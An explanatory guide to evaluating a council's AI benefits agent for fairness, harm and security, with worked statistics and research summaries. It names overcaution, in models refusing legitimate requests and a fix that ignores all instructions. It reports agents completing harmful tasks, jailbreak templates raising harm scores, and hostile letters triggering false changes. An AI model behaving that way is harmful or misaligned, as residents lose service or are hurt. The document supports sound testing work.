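When a group is too small even for this, people should read every conversation and watch volunteers use the agent. If a blind resident can't get past the upload button, the council doesn't need statistics to know there is a barrier.

Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so the council should check whether a surprising gap also appears in new cases.

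### Access needs, long conversations and people who give up

A resident who can't operate the chat gets no result, so accessibility is a fairness question. Boban recommends testing every interface against level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, version 2.2. Those guidelines cover matters like whether a screen reader can identify a button, but an agent can meet them and still write replies that some residents can't follow. Boban warns that AI systems may rely on users reading and writing fluently, which excludes people with dyslexia or learning disabilities. The Equality Act requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so treating everyone identically may not be enough. Some residents will need longer time-outs or a direct route to an officer.

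If the council adds a telephone version, the agent also has to understand how residents speak. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three companies' voice agents with synthetic callers. Replacing American accents with more diverse ones lowered task completion in retail by 1 point for Google's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. These figures are only indicative because the voices were synthetic. The agents most often got stuck when checking identity, because they misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. A fairness test that starts after the identity check would miss these failures.

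According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), speech systems can also mistake the pauses of people who stutter for silence, and cut off people with dementia who need time to plan the rest of a sentence. Average accuracy can hide such failures. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes systems that got many crucial words wrong in medical speech that mixed two languages, even when overall recognition seemed acceptable. The council should score names, dates and amounts separately, and include residents with limited English who switch languages mid-sentence in its tests.

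Small differences in success rate at each step add up over a long conversation. If a task requires ten independent steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time for one group and 97% for another, the agent completes about 90% of tasks for the first group and 74% for the second. Even when the result is the same, one resident may need six messages and another twenty. The council should compare the number of messages, repeated questions and requests for extra documents across groups. Morla and colleagues let models ask for more information before deciding and found no consistent difference between groups, but the models never received the information they asked for, so the test did not cover a real exchange.

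An unfair agent can look fair if the evaluation counts only finished conversations, because that leaves out people who give up. Suppose the agent is right in 95% of finished conversations in both languages, but 5% of English speakers and 20% of Somali speakers leave before the end. Then about 90% of the English speakers who start get the right result, compared with 76% of the Somali speakers. Tests with simulated callers may miss this gap, since Ray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were more patient than real callers. The council should log every start and the last step reached, then check whether residents who left early submitted their change some other way.

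Other claimants never start a conversation, so they don't appear in the agent's logs. Evaluators can find out whom the service doesn't reach by comparing its users with the full list of claimants, and phoning or writing to some of those who are missing.

### Explaining a gap, then fixing or justifying it

The council first checks whether the groups had comparable cases. In part of Vohra and Ravikiran's data, an apparent gap against Black applicants shrank from 0.32 to 0.01 once they corrected for differences in the applications each group received.

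The next step is to sort the failures by where they began: a misread document, a misunderstood message, a wrong rule or a skipped action. Suppose 32 of 640 valid requests fail in English and 58 of 640 fail in Somali. If 20 of the 26 extra failures concern the income limit, the cause may be an outdated Somali guidance page, which the council can correct quickly. It then retests both languages with new requests. The report should give each group's failure rate as well as the difference, because raising the English failure rate to 9% would also close the gap, without helping anyone.

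Fixed thresholds need similar care. A sample result in Boban's framework passes a system because no significant disparity exceeds 3%. Failure rates of 1% and 3.9% would pass by that standard, even though the agent fails one group almost four times as often as the other.

Boban's framework requires both technical staff and policy or legal staff to review the results, and any remaining disparity to be "consciously signed-off with rationale". The council's justification should include the size of the gap and its uncertainty, whom it disadvantages, which fixes the council tried, and when it will review the gap again. The council should also explain how it will protect residents in the meantime, such as by sending Somali questions about the income limit to an officer who speaks Somali. If the gap comes from the benefit rules themselves, it is a matter for harm evaluation. Withdrawing the agent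 from Somali speakers would remove its errors, but the council would also need to justify this in writing if they then had to wait longer than everyone else.

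## Harm evaluation: what can go wrong for people even when the agent works?

A tenant could lose their home because of the benefits agent even if it resisted every hidden instruction, filed every change correctly and served all groups equally well. To find such harms, the council traces how each use of the agent could hurt someone, consults the people affected, tests whether the agent helps with harmful requests, watches people use it, and examines its effects on the whole service. It then decides which harms it will not accept and how residents can appeal.

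### Robodebt: harm by design

Robodebt, the Australian scheme mentioned earlier, ran from 2015 to 2019. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme used yearly income from tax records. When the figures disagreed, the person was asked to explain. If they couldn't produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the system averaged their yearly income over 26 fortnights.

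In a simplified example with invented figures, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half they earn nothing and receive a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. They report everything correctly and owe nothing. Averaging their income over the year puts it at A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$50. The system therefore bills them A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, or A$5,850 in total.

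In 2021, Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Robodebt would have passed both security tests and any reliability tests based on its specification, because the tax data was genuine and the system divided correctly every time.

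The scheme would have failed testing if the testers had taken their expected answers from social security law. But testers who do this are questioning the specification, which is the job of harm evaluation. Even a failed test might not have stopped the scheme, since the department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

### Three levels at which harm appears

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and what it does to institutions and society. At the time, most safety evaluation covered only the first. In the paper's example of misinformation, a test of the system can show that it produces false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who reads them and where. Whether public trust suffers depends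 on further factors, such as whether fact-checkers exist.

For the benefits agent, the first level includes how it explains the savings limit. The second is whether an eligible resident gives up after reading the explanation. The third is whether fewer eligible people across the city claim benefits. Evaluators can work on all three at once.

The US standards institute NIST built a similar programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines model testing, which checks claimed capabilities with fixed prompts; red teaming, in which people try to break an application's rules; and field testing, in which people use it normally. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless stand-ins. For example, a TV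 guide that must not reveal spoilers represented systems that hold private or dangerous information.

Annotators judged the conversations, and human testers filled in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (2025) describes how NIST combines the answers in a "measurement tree", where scores for single questions are combined into a score for each kind of test, and those into an overall score. NIST (2025) gives three examples, scored from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

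| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns cover different applications and tasks, so only comparisons within a column make sense. The TV guide looked safest under fixed prompts and riskiest with ordinary users, while the meal planner showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who ran only one kind of test would have misjudged at least one of them. In all three examples the overall score equals the worst of the three results, which is sensible because a good result in one test can't hide a bad one in another. But the numbers are rough, since model testing used three to eight prompts per task, and *Branching Out* warns against ranking models by pilot scores that don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

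ARIA is still developing, and NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, offers a more general four-stage method for designing an assessment and explicitly covers agents. Neither offers a certificate the council could work towards, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme.

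The pilot also left gaps that matter to a council. Its applications were chatbots, which could not change anyone's records. Each session paired one tester with one application, so the pilot could not detect effects on institutions, such as longer telephone queues.

### Tracing the harm and asking the people affected

An impact assessment starts with the agent's correct actions and traces how they affect people. In one example from the council's register, the agent correctly records a tenant's new job, and the case system then suspends the claim for weeks while it recalculates. Some laws require an impact assessment, and the later review of the safety case covers that requirement.

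The register lists an estimated 50 such cases a month. Suppose the council's rent records show that 20 of those tenants then miss a rent payment and 4 receive a notice from their landlord. At each step, the assessor asks who is hurt, whether anyone would notice, and what would prevent the next step. The best fix here is to change the case system rather than the agent. If the system kept paying at the old rate until an officer had checked the claim, it would prevent most of the missed rent payments, although the council would have to recover some overpayments later.

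Staff can't trace all of these chains on their own. A tenant may know that the suspension letter usually arrives after the rent is due, or that people with little phone credit hang up after ten minutes on hold. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the criticism that in-house teams are too uniform and favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would name. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues helped open ARIA's red teaming to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled.

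Open enrolment broadens a team, but people who volunteer for an online contest are unlikely to resemble housing benefit claimants. The council should recruit claimants, carers, landlords and welfare advisers directly, pay them, and meet some of them in person, since an online invitation misses residents who avoid online services.

Participation can also be a formality. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research finding that such exercises often consult affected people without giving them any power over decisions. The council can avoid this by letting participants add dangers to the register and challenge severity ratings, and by answering in writing whenever it rejects a proposal.

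### Does the agent help with harmful requests?

In misuse testing, the user openly asks for something harmful. (Attempts to trick the agent into it belong to security testing.) *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the usual benchmark. It has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 with variations in wording. Each task requires the agent to use several simulated tools. In one, it must find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. The grading checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, wrote to the right address and included the right details.

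The harm score gives partial credit for each check, so it measures both whether the agent attempted the task and how much of it the agent completed. Every malicious task has a harmless version, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport. An agent that fails the harmless versions may have a low harm score simply because it is incompetent.

In the original tests, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the malicious requests and scored 82.2% for harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, but a standard jailbreak template raised its harm score to 68.7%. The benchmark is limited to English and a single user message, and its tools are simpler than real ones.

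A refusal rate can be misleading on its own. As *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains, AgentHarm counts a task as refused if a refusal appears at any point, even after the agent has used some tools. An agent that sends a threatening email and then declines to send a second one would count as refusing. The council should check what the agent did before it refused.

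Newer results vary widely. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports AgentHarm refusal rates of 95.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and 84.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but below 7% for five other models. This is weak evidence about agents because all the models except Claude received the tasks as plain chat prompts and a program searched their replies for refusal keywords.

Harmful tasks are harder to recognise when the instructions look harmless. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, on tasks of this kind. It measured the share of tasks in which an agent went ahead without explicitly refusing in at least one of three runs. Claude models went ahead much less often than other models. Agents built with general frameworks went ahead in about 95% or more of tasks, even when the underlying model had safety training.

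*SEAM* (2026) covers cases where an agent receives a request on one screen and can see on another that carrying it out would hurt someone. In its 102 medical and medication cases, ten model configurations took the harmful action between 20% and 95% of the time, averaging 54%. The council has similar cases. For example, a resident's son, who has authority to act for her, asks for her letters to go to an old address, but a note elsewhere in the file records that her violent ex-partner still lives there.

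The same study shows why testers must count unfinished runs. One configuration of GPT-6.1 took the harmful action in only 0.2% of risky runs, but it hit the step limit in 94.7% of them, usually while cycling between the same pages. *SEAM* therefore does not treat the low rate as evidence that this configuration is safer. Claude Opus 5.5 took no harmful actions and left only 0.4% of risky runs unfinished.

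An agent can also refuse too much. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turns down more legitimate ones. To check the benefits agent for this, testers could pair harmful requests with similar legitimate ones. They could pair a landlord's request for a letter to frighten a tenant into leaving with a request for a lawful notice, and a claimant's question about disguising a partner as a lodger with an honest question about a lodger's rent. If the agent refuses the honest question, the claimant may lose money.

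### Does a harmful answer add any harm?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure "harmful capability uplift", meaning how much more harm a person can do with the AI than with the tools they already have. An agent that explains how to disguise a partner as a lodger may add nothing to the amount of fraud if the same advice is the first result of a web search.

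They recommend comparing people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If *H* is the performance of people with ordinary tools and *HAI* that of people with the AI, the uplift ratio is

*U* = *HAI* / *H*.

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on what the AI produced. If nobody succeeds without the AI but some people do with it, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has created a new capability.

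Evaluations should report the underlying rates alongside the ratio *U*. A rise from 1 to 3 successful offenders per 100 gives *U* = 3, while a rise from 60 to 90 per 100 gives *U* = 1.5, even though it adds 30 successful offenders per 100 rather than 2.

Two biology studies show how much the choice of task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the AI alone often did better still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory for eight weeks. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps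 but had no significant advantage in finishing.

But the laboratory result is uncertain. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing in advance the smallest uplift that would matter and testing whether the results exclude it. They give 5 as an example of a worrying ratio, which this trial's interval excludes.

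*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) similarly found mostly insignificant uplift among 157 participants attempting complete cyberattacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. All three studies used models from 2025, which are much weaker than current ones, so the council should adopt their methods but not rely on their numbers.

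The council's comparison group should have web search and a public chatbot, because dishonest claimants have both. The benefits agent could still add harm by revealing information that isn't available elsewhere, such as which changes an officer reviews. Suppose 30 volunteers prepare a false claim with only those tools, 30 others can also question the agent, and officers who don't know about the test accept 6 claims from the first group and 9 from the second. The second group's acceptance rate is 1.5 times the first's, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 3.7, so the council would need many more volunteers to tell whether the agent helps fraudsters.

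Uplift is also the wrong measure for many harms, because it applies only when someone wants to do harm, and nobody in the Robodebt example did.

### Watching residents and officers

An answer can be correct, and pass a reliability test, but still lead someone to make the wrong decision. For example, people with more than £16,000 in savings normally can't claim Housing Benefit, but those who receive the guarantee part of Pension Credit are exempt from this limit. A pensioner with £17,000 asks an agent about savings, reads that people above the limit "usually" can't claim, and closes the chat without checking whether the exemption applies.

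To find this harm, the council gives volunteers the details of invented residents who are all eligible. Half use the agent and half telephone an officer, and then each decides whether to apply. Suppose 18 of 100 decide not to apply after using the agent, compared with 8 of 100 after telephoning. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 19. Asking the volunteers why they decided not to apply will probably help more than narrowing the interval, because their reasons show which sentences need rewriting.

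Officers can come to rely on the agent too much. The council can measure this by planting known errors among the changes that officers are asked to approve, and removing any they miss before the changes take effect. Officers should know that the council does this, but not which cases it has planted. If they caught 75% of the planted errors in the first week but 35% in the twelfth, that would suggest they were relying on the agent more and checking its work less carefully.

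A fall like that can outweigh an improvement in the agent. If 2% of its proposals are wrong and officers catch 75% of the errors, 0.5% of all proposals are wrong and go uncaught. If a better model halves the error rate to 1% but officers now catch only 35% of the errors, that figure rises to 0.65%. The council could give officers more time per case, or have them read the evidence in some cases before they see the agent's proposal.

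Residents also need a way to reach a person. Testers should ask for a person at every stage of a conversation, including when the identity check fails and when the office is closed. They should also time how long an officer takes to reply, not counting automatic messages that promise a callback.

### Effects on the whole service

Some harms come from what the council does once the agent seems to be working. Before launch, ten telephone officers can each take 600 calls a month, which covers the 5,500 that come in. After launch, calls fall to 4,000 a month and the council cuts the team to six. Even at the old rate, six officers could take only 3,600 calls, and each now manages only 500 because the agent handles the simple calls and the remaining ones take longer. A thousand calls a month go unanswered, many of them from people the agent couldn't help.

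No test of the agent would reveal this, so the council has to estimate it from staffing plans and call records before launch. A trial in one district, with the telephone team at full strength, would give better figures. The council should be careful about using the number of complaints as a measure, since it may fall because residents can't get through to complain.

### Setting limits and hearing appeals

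The council should write down what it will not accept before it sees the results, because a team that has spent a year building an agent will be tempted to find any result tolerable. Elected councillors should approve the limits after hearing from tenants. For the benefits agent, they might be:

- No payment stops because of a change the agent filed until the resident has had notice and time to reply.
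- Eligible people give up no more often after using the agent than after telephoning.
- Officers catch at least 70% of planted errors, in any week.
- At least 95% of residents who ask for a person reach one within a working day.

On the invented figures above, the agent breaks the first three limits and may break the fourth because of the unanswered calls. The first limit allows no exceptions, so the council can't justify 50 suspended claims by pointing to faster service for everyone else.

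Some harm will still occur, so residents need a working appeal process. The notice should explain in the resident's language what changed, what evidence the change was based on, and how to object. A person with the power to reverse the change should decide the appeal, and payments should continue in the meantime. The evaluators can test the process by asking volunteers to appeal using only the notice.

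Successful appeals must also lead to changes in the system. Members of Australia's appeals tribunal rejected Robodebt debts in individual cases, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped averaging other people's incomes. If 12 of 15 appeals against the benefits agent's changes succeed, the council should review similar changes that nobody appealed. The error rate among those changes may be lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but many residents with valid complaints never appeal.

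### Are these findings just opinions?

Harm evaluation involves judgement, as do the other assessments, in which the council had to decide what counts as a successful attack or a correct handover. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluation is never neutral, because somebody chooses what to measure and which result is good enough. An engineer may still object that "critical harm" depends on who is judging, whereas a false change in a database is a fact. The objection has some merit, but many findings in harm evaluation are also plain counts, such as suspended claims or missed errors.

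When evaluators have to use judgement, written criteria and more than one rater let others check the result. A criterion such as "the tenant missed a rent payment within 30 days of the change" can be checked against records, whereas raters may disagree about what counts as "serious hardship". Two people should rate each finding separately on a severity scale with an example for every level, and the council should publish how often they agreed.

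Simple agreement can flatter the raters, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) had AI judges score responses for harm from 1 to 5, counting 3 or more as harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed on 89.8% of 400 items. Because they labelled 78% and 79% of items harmful, they would have agreed on about 66% by chance (0.78 × 0.79 + 0.22 × 0.21). Correcting for this gives a kappa of (0.898 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.70, which researchers usually regard as substantial agreement. The study also repeated a main result with a stricter cut-off of 4. The council should also test its decisions with a stricter cut-off and discuss further any that change.

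Human raters need practice as well. In ARIA's pilot, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 964 uncalibrated judgements about whether rules were broken. NIST reports that all 267 calibrated judgements were a clear yes or no, although the two sets may not cover the same conversations.

Raters can agree and still be wrong. Three officers who have never lived on benefits might all rate a three-week suspension as "marginal". The council should include people who have claimed housing benefit among its raters. Where they rate a harm as critical and officers rate it as marginal, the council should report both ratings with their reasons instead of an average.

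## What each result proves, and what it cannot prove for the others

After all three assessments, the council may have three reports that each end in "passed". The word means something different in each, because the testers chose their cases in different ways and collected different evidence.

| | Security testing | Trust and safety assurance | Harm evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can someone make the agent act against its users or operator? | Does it do its job dependably, and equally well for different groups? | What harm can it do, even when it works as specified? |
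| Cause of a failure | An adversary | An error or fault in the agent or its tools | The agent's purpose, the rules it follows, or how people use it |
| Choice of cases | Testers search for whatever is most likely to break the agent | Testers sample the expected work, with extra cases for small groups | Evaluators trace consequences and consult the people affected |
| Unit of evidence | A reproducible attack, with the effort behind it | A success rate, with its margin of error | A documented path from an action to a harm, with a severity rating |
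| Meaning of a failure | A weakness exists | The rate misses its target, or the gap between groups is too wide | The harm exceeds a limit the council set |
| Meaning of a pass | These testers, with this access and time, found no way in | The rate probably meets the target for cases like those in the sample | Evaluators found no harm beyond the limits, among the harms they looked for |
| Expiry | The agent changes, or somebody invents a new attack | The agent, its tools or the mix of requests changes | The agent, the benefit rules, staffing or the council's limits change |

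Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. A security result can expire sooner, because a new attack may appear overnight even if the council's system has not changed.

### Proof, estimate and judgement

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even if every other tester's attempts fail. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

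Testers can check narrower goals, such as "the agent's login cannot open records outside the resident's claim". Meeting such a goal is useful evidence, but it covers only the attacks the council thought of. Herley notes that an attacker who violates the defender's assumptions can still do damage even when every goal is met. For example, an attacker might steal an officer's password while the agent stays within its record limits.

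In a reliability test, one failure proves much less. The council's 97% target allows 600 failures in 20,000 conversations a month, so the testers need to estimate the agent's success rate. If the agent handles 392 of 400 tasks correctly, the estimate is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96.1% to 99.0%. The agent has probably met the target, but the test does not rule out a slight miss.

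A harm finding depends on both the facts and the limits the council has chosen, so two councils could agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. The verdict can also change without any change to the agent, for instance if councillors tighten a limit after hearing from tenants.

### What a clean test still allows

Suppose testers run 300 ordinary conversations, chosen at random, and the agent never files a change that the resident did not request. The true rate of this error could still be above zero. Let *p* be the chance of the error in one conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The council wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean result becomes implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%. It therefore solves

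(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

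If 300 test conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the benefits agent could still be filing unrequested changes in up to 200 of its 20,000 conversations a month. The council would need 30,000 test conversations without a failure to lower that bound to two a month.

The figure of 200 is an upper limit and would make a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people reuse them in predictions, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. If the council starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, it would estimate about 66 errors a month from the 300 clean trials. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives about 33. Neither estimate uses what the council already knows, such as how often similar agents make this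 error.

The bound also depends on whether the testers counted runs or tasks. Sixty tasks run five times each make 300 runs, but if the agent nearly always does the same thing on the same task, those runs provide little more evidence than 60 trials. The bound is then close to 5%, or 1,000 conversations a month. The testers may also have missed errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If the council's AI judge misses a quarter of the errors, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

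For small groups the bound is much looser. About six of 300 random conversations would be in Somali, and six clean trials are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. (With so few cases the shortcut is inaccurate, so this figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).)

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The rule of three works only if future cases resemble the sample, and an adversary chooses cases because they are unusual. Suppose one odd letter layout always makes the agent file a false change, and it occurs in one ordinary letter in 100,000. A random sample of 300 letters has a 0.3% chance of including that layout, so the test will almost certainly miss the fault. If every conversation involved a letter, honest residents would trigger the fault two or three times a year. A fraudster who discovers the layout can use it in every letter.

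Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, express the difference mathematically. Work on accidents usually tries to reduce the average loss over the cases that normally occur, while work on security tries to reduce the worst loss an adversary can cause. If *L*(*x*) is the loss from case *x*, *D* is the normal mix of cases and *A* is the set an attacker can produce, the two quantities are

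average loss = E[*L*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

worst loss = max *L*(*x*), over all *x* in *A*.

A random sample gives a good estimate of the average but little information about the maximum, because the worst case may be too rare to appear in it.

Testing with hostile letters instead of ordinary ones still gives a bound that applies only to letters like those tested. If 500 hostile letters all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, for letters that these testers might have written in the same way. An attacker next month may think of a better method, which this limit would not cover.

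### Three passes and how people misread them

Suppose the council has retested its latest security fix and now receives three favourable reports on the benefits agent.

The security report records that three testers attacked the agent for ten days and that none of their last 500 hostile letters produced a false change. Because the test contained only hostile letters, it cannot show that the agent handles ordinary ones correctly. The head of benefits operations nevertheless concludes that the agent reads letters well, and cancels a planned check of uploads. An agent can resist hostile letters by ignoring instructions of every kind. If the fix works that way, the agent may also disregard a landlord's "Please use the new rent from 1 April", and the tenant will get the wrong payment.

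According to the reliability report, the agent handled 392 of 400 tasks correctly and, across 2,000 runs, never disclosed an address before the identity check. These results do not establish the head of information security's conclusion that a violent ex-partner could not get an address from the agent, because the tasks came from ordinary requests. Ordinary residents do not impersonate each other or guess at street names until the agent confirms one.

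Researchers have made a similar mistake in cryptography. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* reviewed 12 studies of schemes that derive secret keys from biological data. Several studies presented passing randomness tests as evidence of cryptographic strength, but these tests show only that an output looks random. An attacker might still be able to reproduce it. The review examined 24 security claims and found none fully supported.

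The director of housing also can't conclude from the same reliability report that a correctly handled claim leaves the tenant unharmed. If the agent correctly files a tenant's new job, the test counts a success even if the case system then suspends the claim. A higher success rate could even mean more suspensions, if the agent used to miss some of those jobs.

In the harm report, the evaluators measured the agent and the officers working together, so their result cannot justify the finance director's proposal to save money by dropping the officers' approval. Officers caught 80% of planted errors, no payment stopped without notice, and volunteers gave up no more often than people who telephoned. The director infers that the agent makes few mistakes, but the officers may be the reason the harm is low. Suppose they review 3,000 proposed changes a month, of which 4% are wrong. At that rate, they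 catch 96 of the 120 errors and miss 24. Without them, all 120 would reach residents' claims.

### The UK framework: one scheme for everything

A council could avoid separate reports by using a scheme that covers all three questions. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK cross-government testing framework, lists 21 quality attributes in four themes. They include security, reliability, fairness, safety and ethical compliance, alongside practical matters such as maintainability and accessibility. Nine modules describe the testing work:

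- data and input validation
- functionality
- bias and fairness
- explainability and transparency
- robustness and adversarial testing
- performance and efficiency
- system and integration testing
- user acceptance and ethical review
- continuous monitoring and improvement

One table maps the attributes to the modules, and another maps them to project stages, from planning to live monitoring. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), the official announcement, explains that departments can choose modules to suit a system's type and risk. The framework came from a workshop in March 2025, and a beta version followed in June.

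The framework's breadth is an advantage, because a council that works through the 21 attributes is unlikely to forget accessibility or to launch an agent without checking that staff can switch it off. "Side effects and reward hacking" is a separate attribute, so the framework covers the danger that is often nobody's responsibility, such as the agent recording a hypothetical house move as fact. A shared vocabulary should also help departments understand each other's evidence, and the framework calls for retesting whenever the model or its data changes.

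Reducing all these results to one page causes problems. The framework includes a sample summary that it calls "effectively a scorecard". Accuracy passes because it meets a 90% target, and reliability passes because the system did not crash in a 24-hour test. Under security, the testers found two vulnerabilities.

Each scorecard entry leaves out something a decision-maker needs. For the benefits agent, 90% accuracy would mean about 2,000 wrong results a month. The rule of three also applies to time, so if crashes occur at random at a steady rate, one day without a crash is compatible with an average of up to three a day. A less thorough team might have found neither of the two vulnerabilities, so unless the scorecard records testing effort, weaker testing can lead to a better score.

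Adding up the entries would be worse, because an agent that passes 20 of 21 attributes would score 95% even if the one failure lets strangers read residents' addresses. The framework does not recommend such a total, and it describes itself as neither a checklist nor a rigid standard. Under it, teams should deal with ethical and safety problems or have the governing body explicitly accept them.

The framework's categories still make some results easier to misread. The robustness module covers behaviour under "stress, uncertainty, or attack", so a single pass there could mean that the agent coped with a broken tool or that it resisted a determined fraudster. The council can use the framework as an index of the work to do, provided it records for every entry which question the result answers, who chose the cases and how many there were.

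### Should one team manage all three?

Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage safety and security together, partly because the safety and security communities can both overlook important risks. In one of their examples, US rules already required medical device manufacturers to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Safety measures also need protection, because a filter that blocks harmful answers offers little safety if an attacker can get around it.

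The same paper also gives good reasons to keep the results separate. The two kinds of work need different expertise, and a team that treats them as one may neglect whichever it knows less about. In a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models, Qi and colleagues found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of those five were about AI security. A combined verdict can also lead people to discard a useful safeguard. An instruction to ask residents for confirmation may not stop a skilled attacker, but if it halves accidental filings, the council should keep it.

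Confidentiality is another reason for separate reports. A council can publish its reliability and harm findings in full, but it has to restrict the details of working attacks. The United States faced a similar problem during nuclear cooperation. It often found safety technology easier to share than security techniques, because sharing those techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

Lin and colleagues distinguish sharply between safety and security, and write that "Neither dimension can compensate for deficiencies in the other". They still call for unified risk management by teams with mixed expertise. Both papers therefore want distinct objectives under common management, though they differ in emphasis. It would be sensible for the council to run separate tests and report separate results, but keep one risk register and have one body make the decisions. If a small council has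 only one tester, that person can still write three sets of findings.

### When a fix for one problem causes another

The best argument for managing the three together is that a fix can improve one result and worsen another. Suppose the council adds a stricter filter that blocks chat messages resembling attacks. Of the 20,000 conversations a month, 2,000 are with residents who write in a dialect. The filter wrongly blocks 6% of those conversations and 1% of the rest.

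| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per 1,000 hostile messages | 20 | 5 |
| Wrongly blocked, standard English and other languages | 0 of 18,000 | 180 of 18,000 (1%) |
| Wrongly blocked, dialect | 0 of 2,000 | 120 of 2,000 (6%) |
| Ordinary conversations with the right result | 98% | about 96.5% |

The security team can truthfully report that attacks succeed 75% less often. But reliability has fallen below the 97% target, and residents who write in dialect are six times as likely to have their conversations blocked.

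Research on filters for harmful content makes this kind of damage plausible. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite earlier work in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. They attribute such errors to systems that judge a message by its wording instead of what it does. They tested five open systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar.

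Filters can also miss harmful text written in a dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote 4,616 image-generation prompts in five dialects of English. One text filter flagged harmless dialect prompts too often, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that safety measures could miss dialect wording, so people who wrote that way received less filtered answers. Neither study tested filters against prompt injection, so the council has to test its own. It should count both missed attacks and wrongly blocked messages for each group, because a filter that flags almost nothing in a dialect would seem to treat its speakers well if only wrongly blocked messages were counted.

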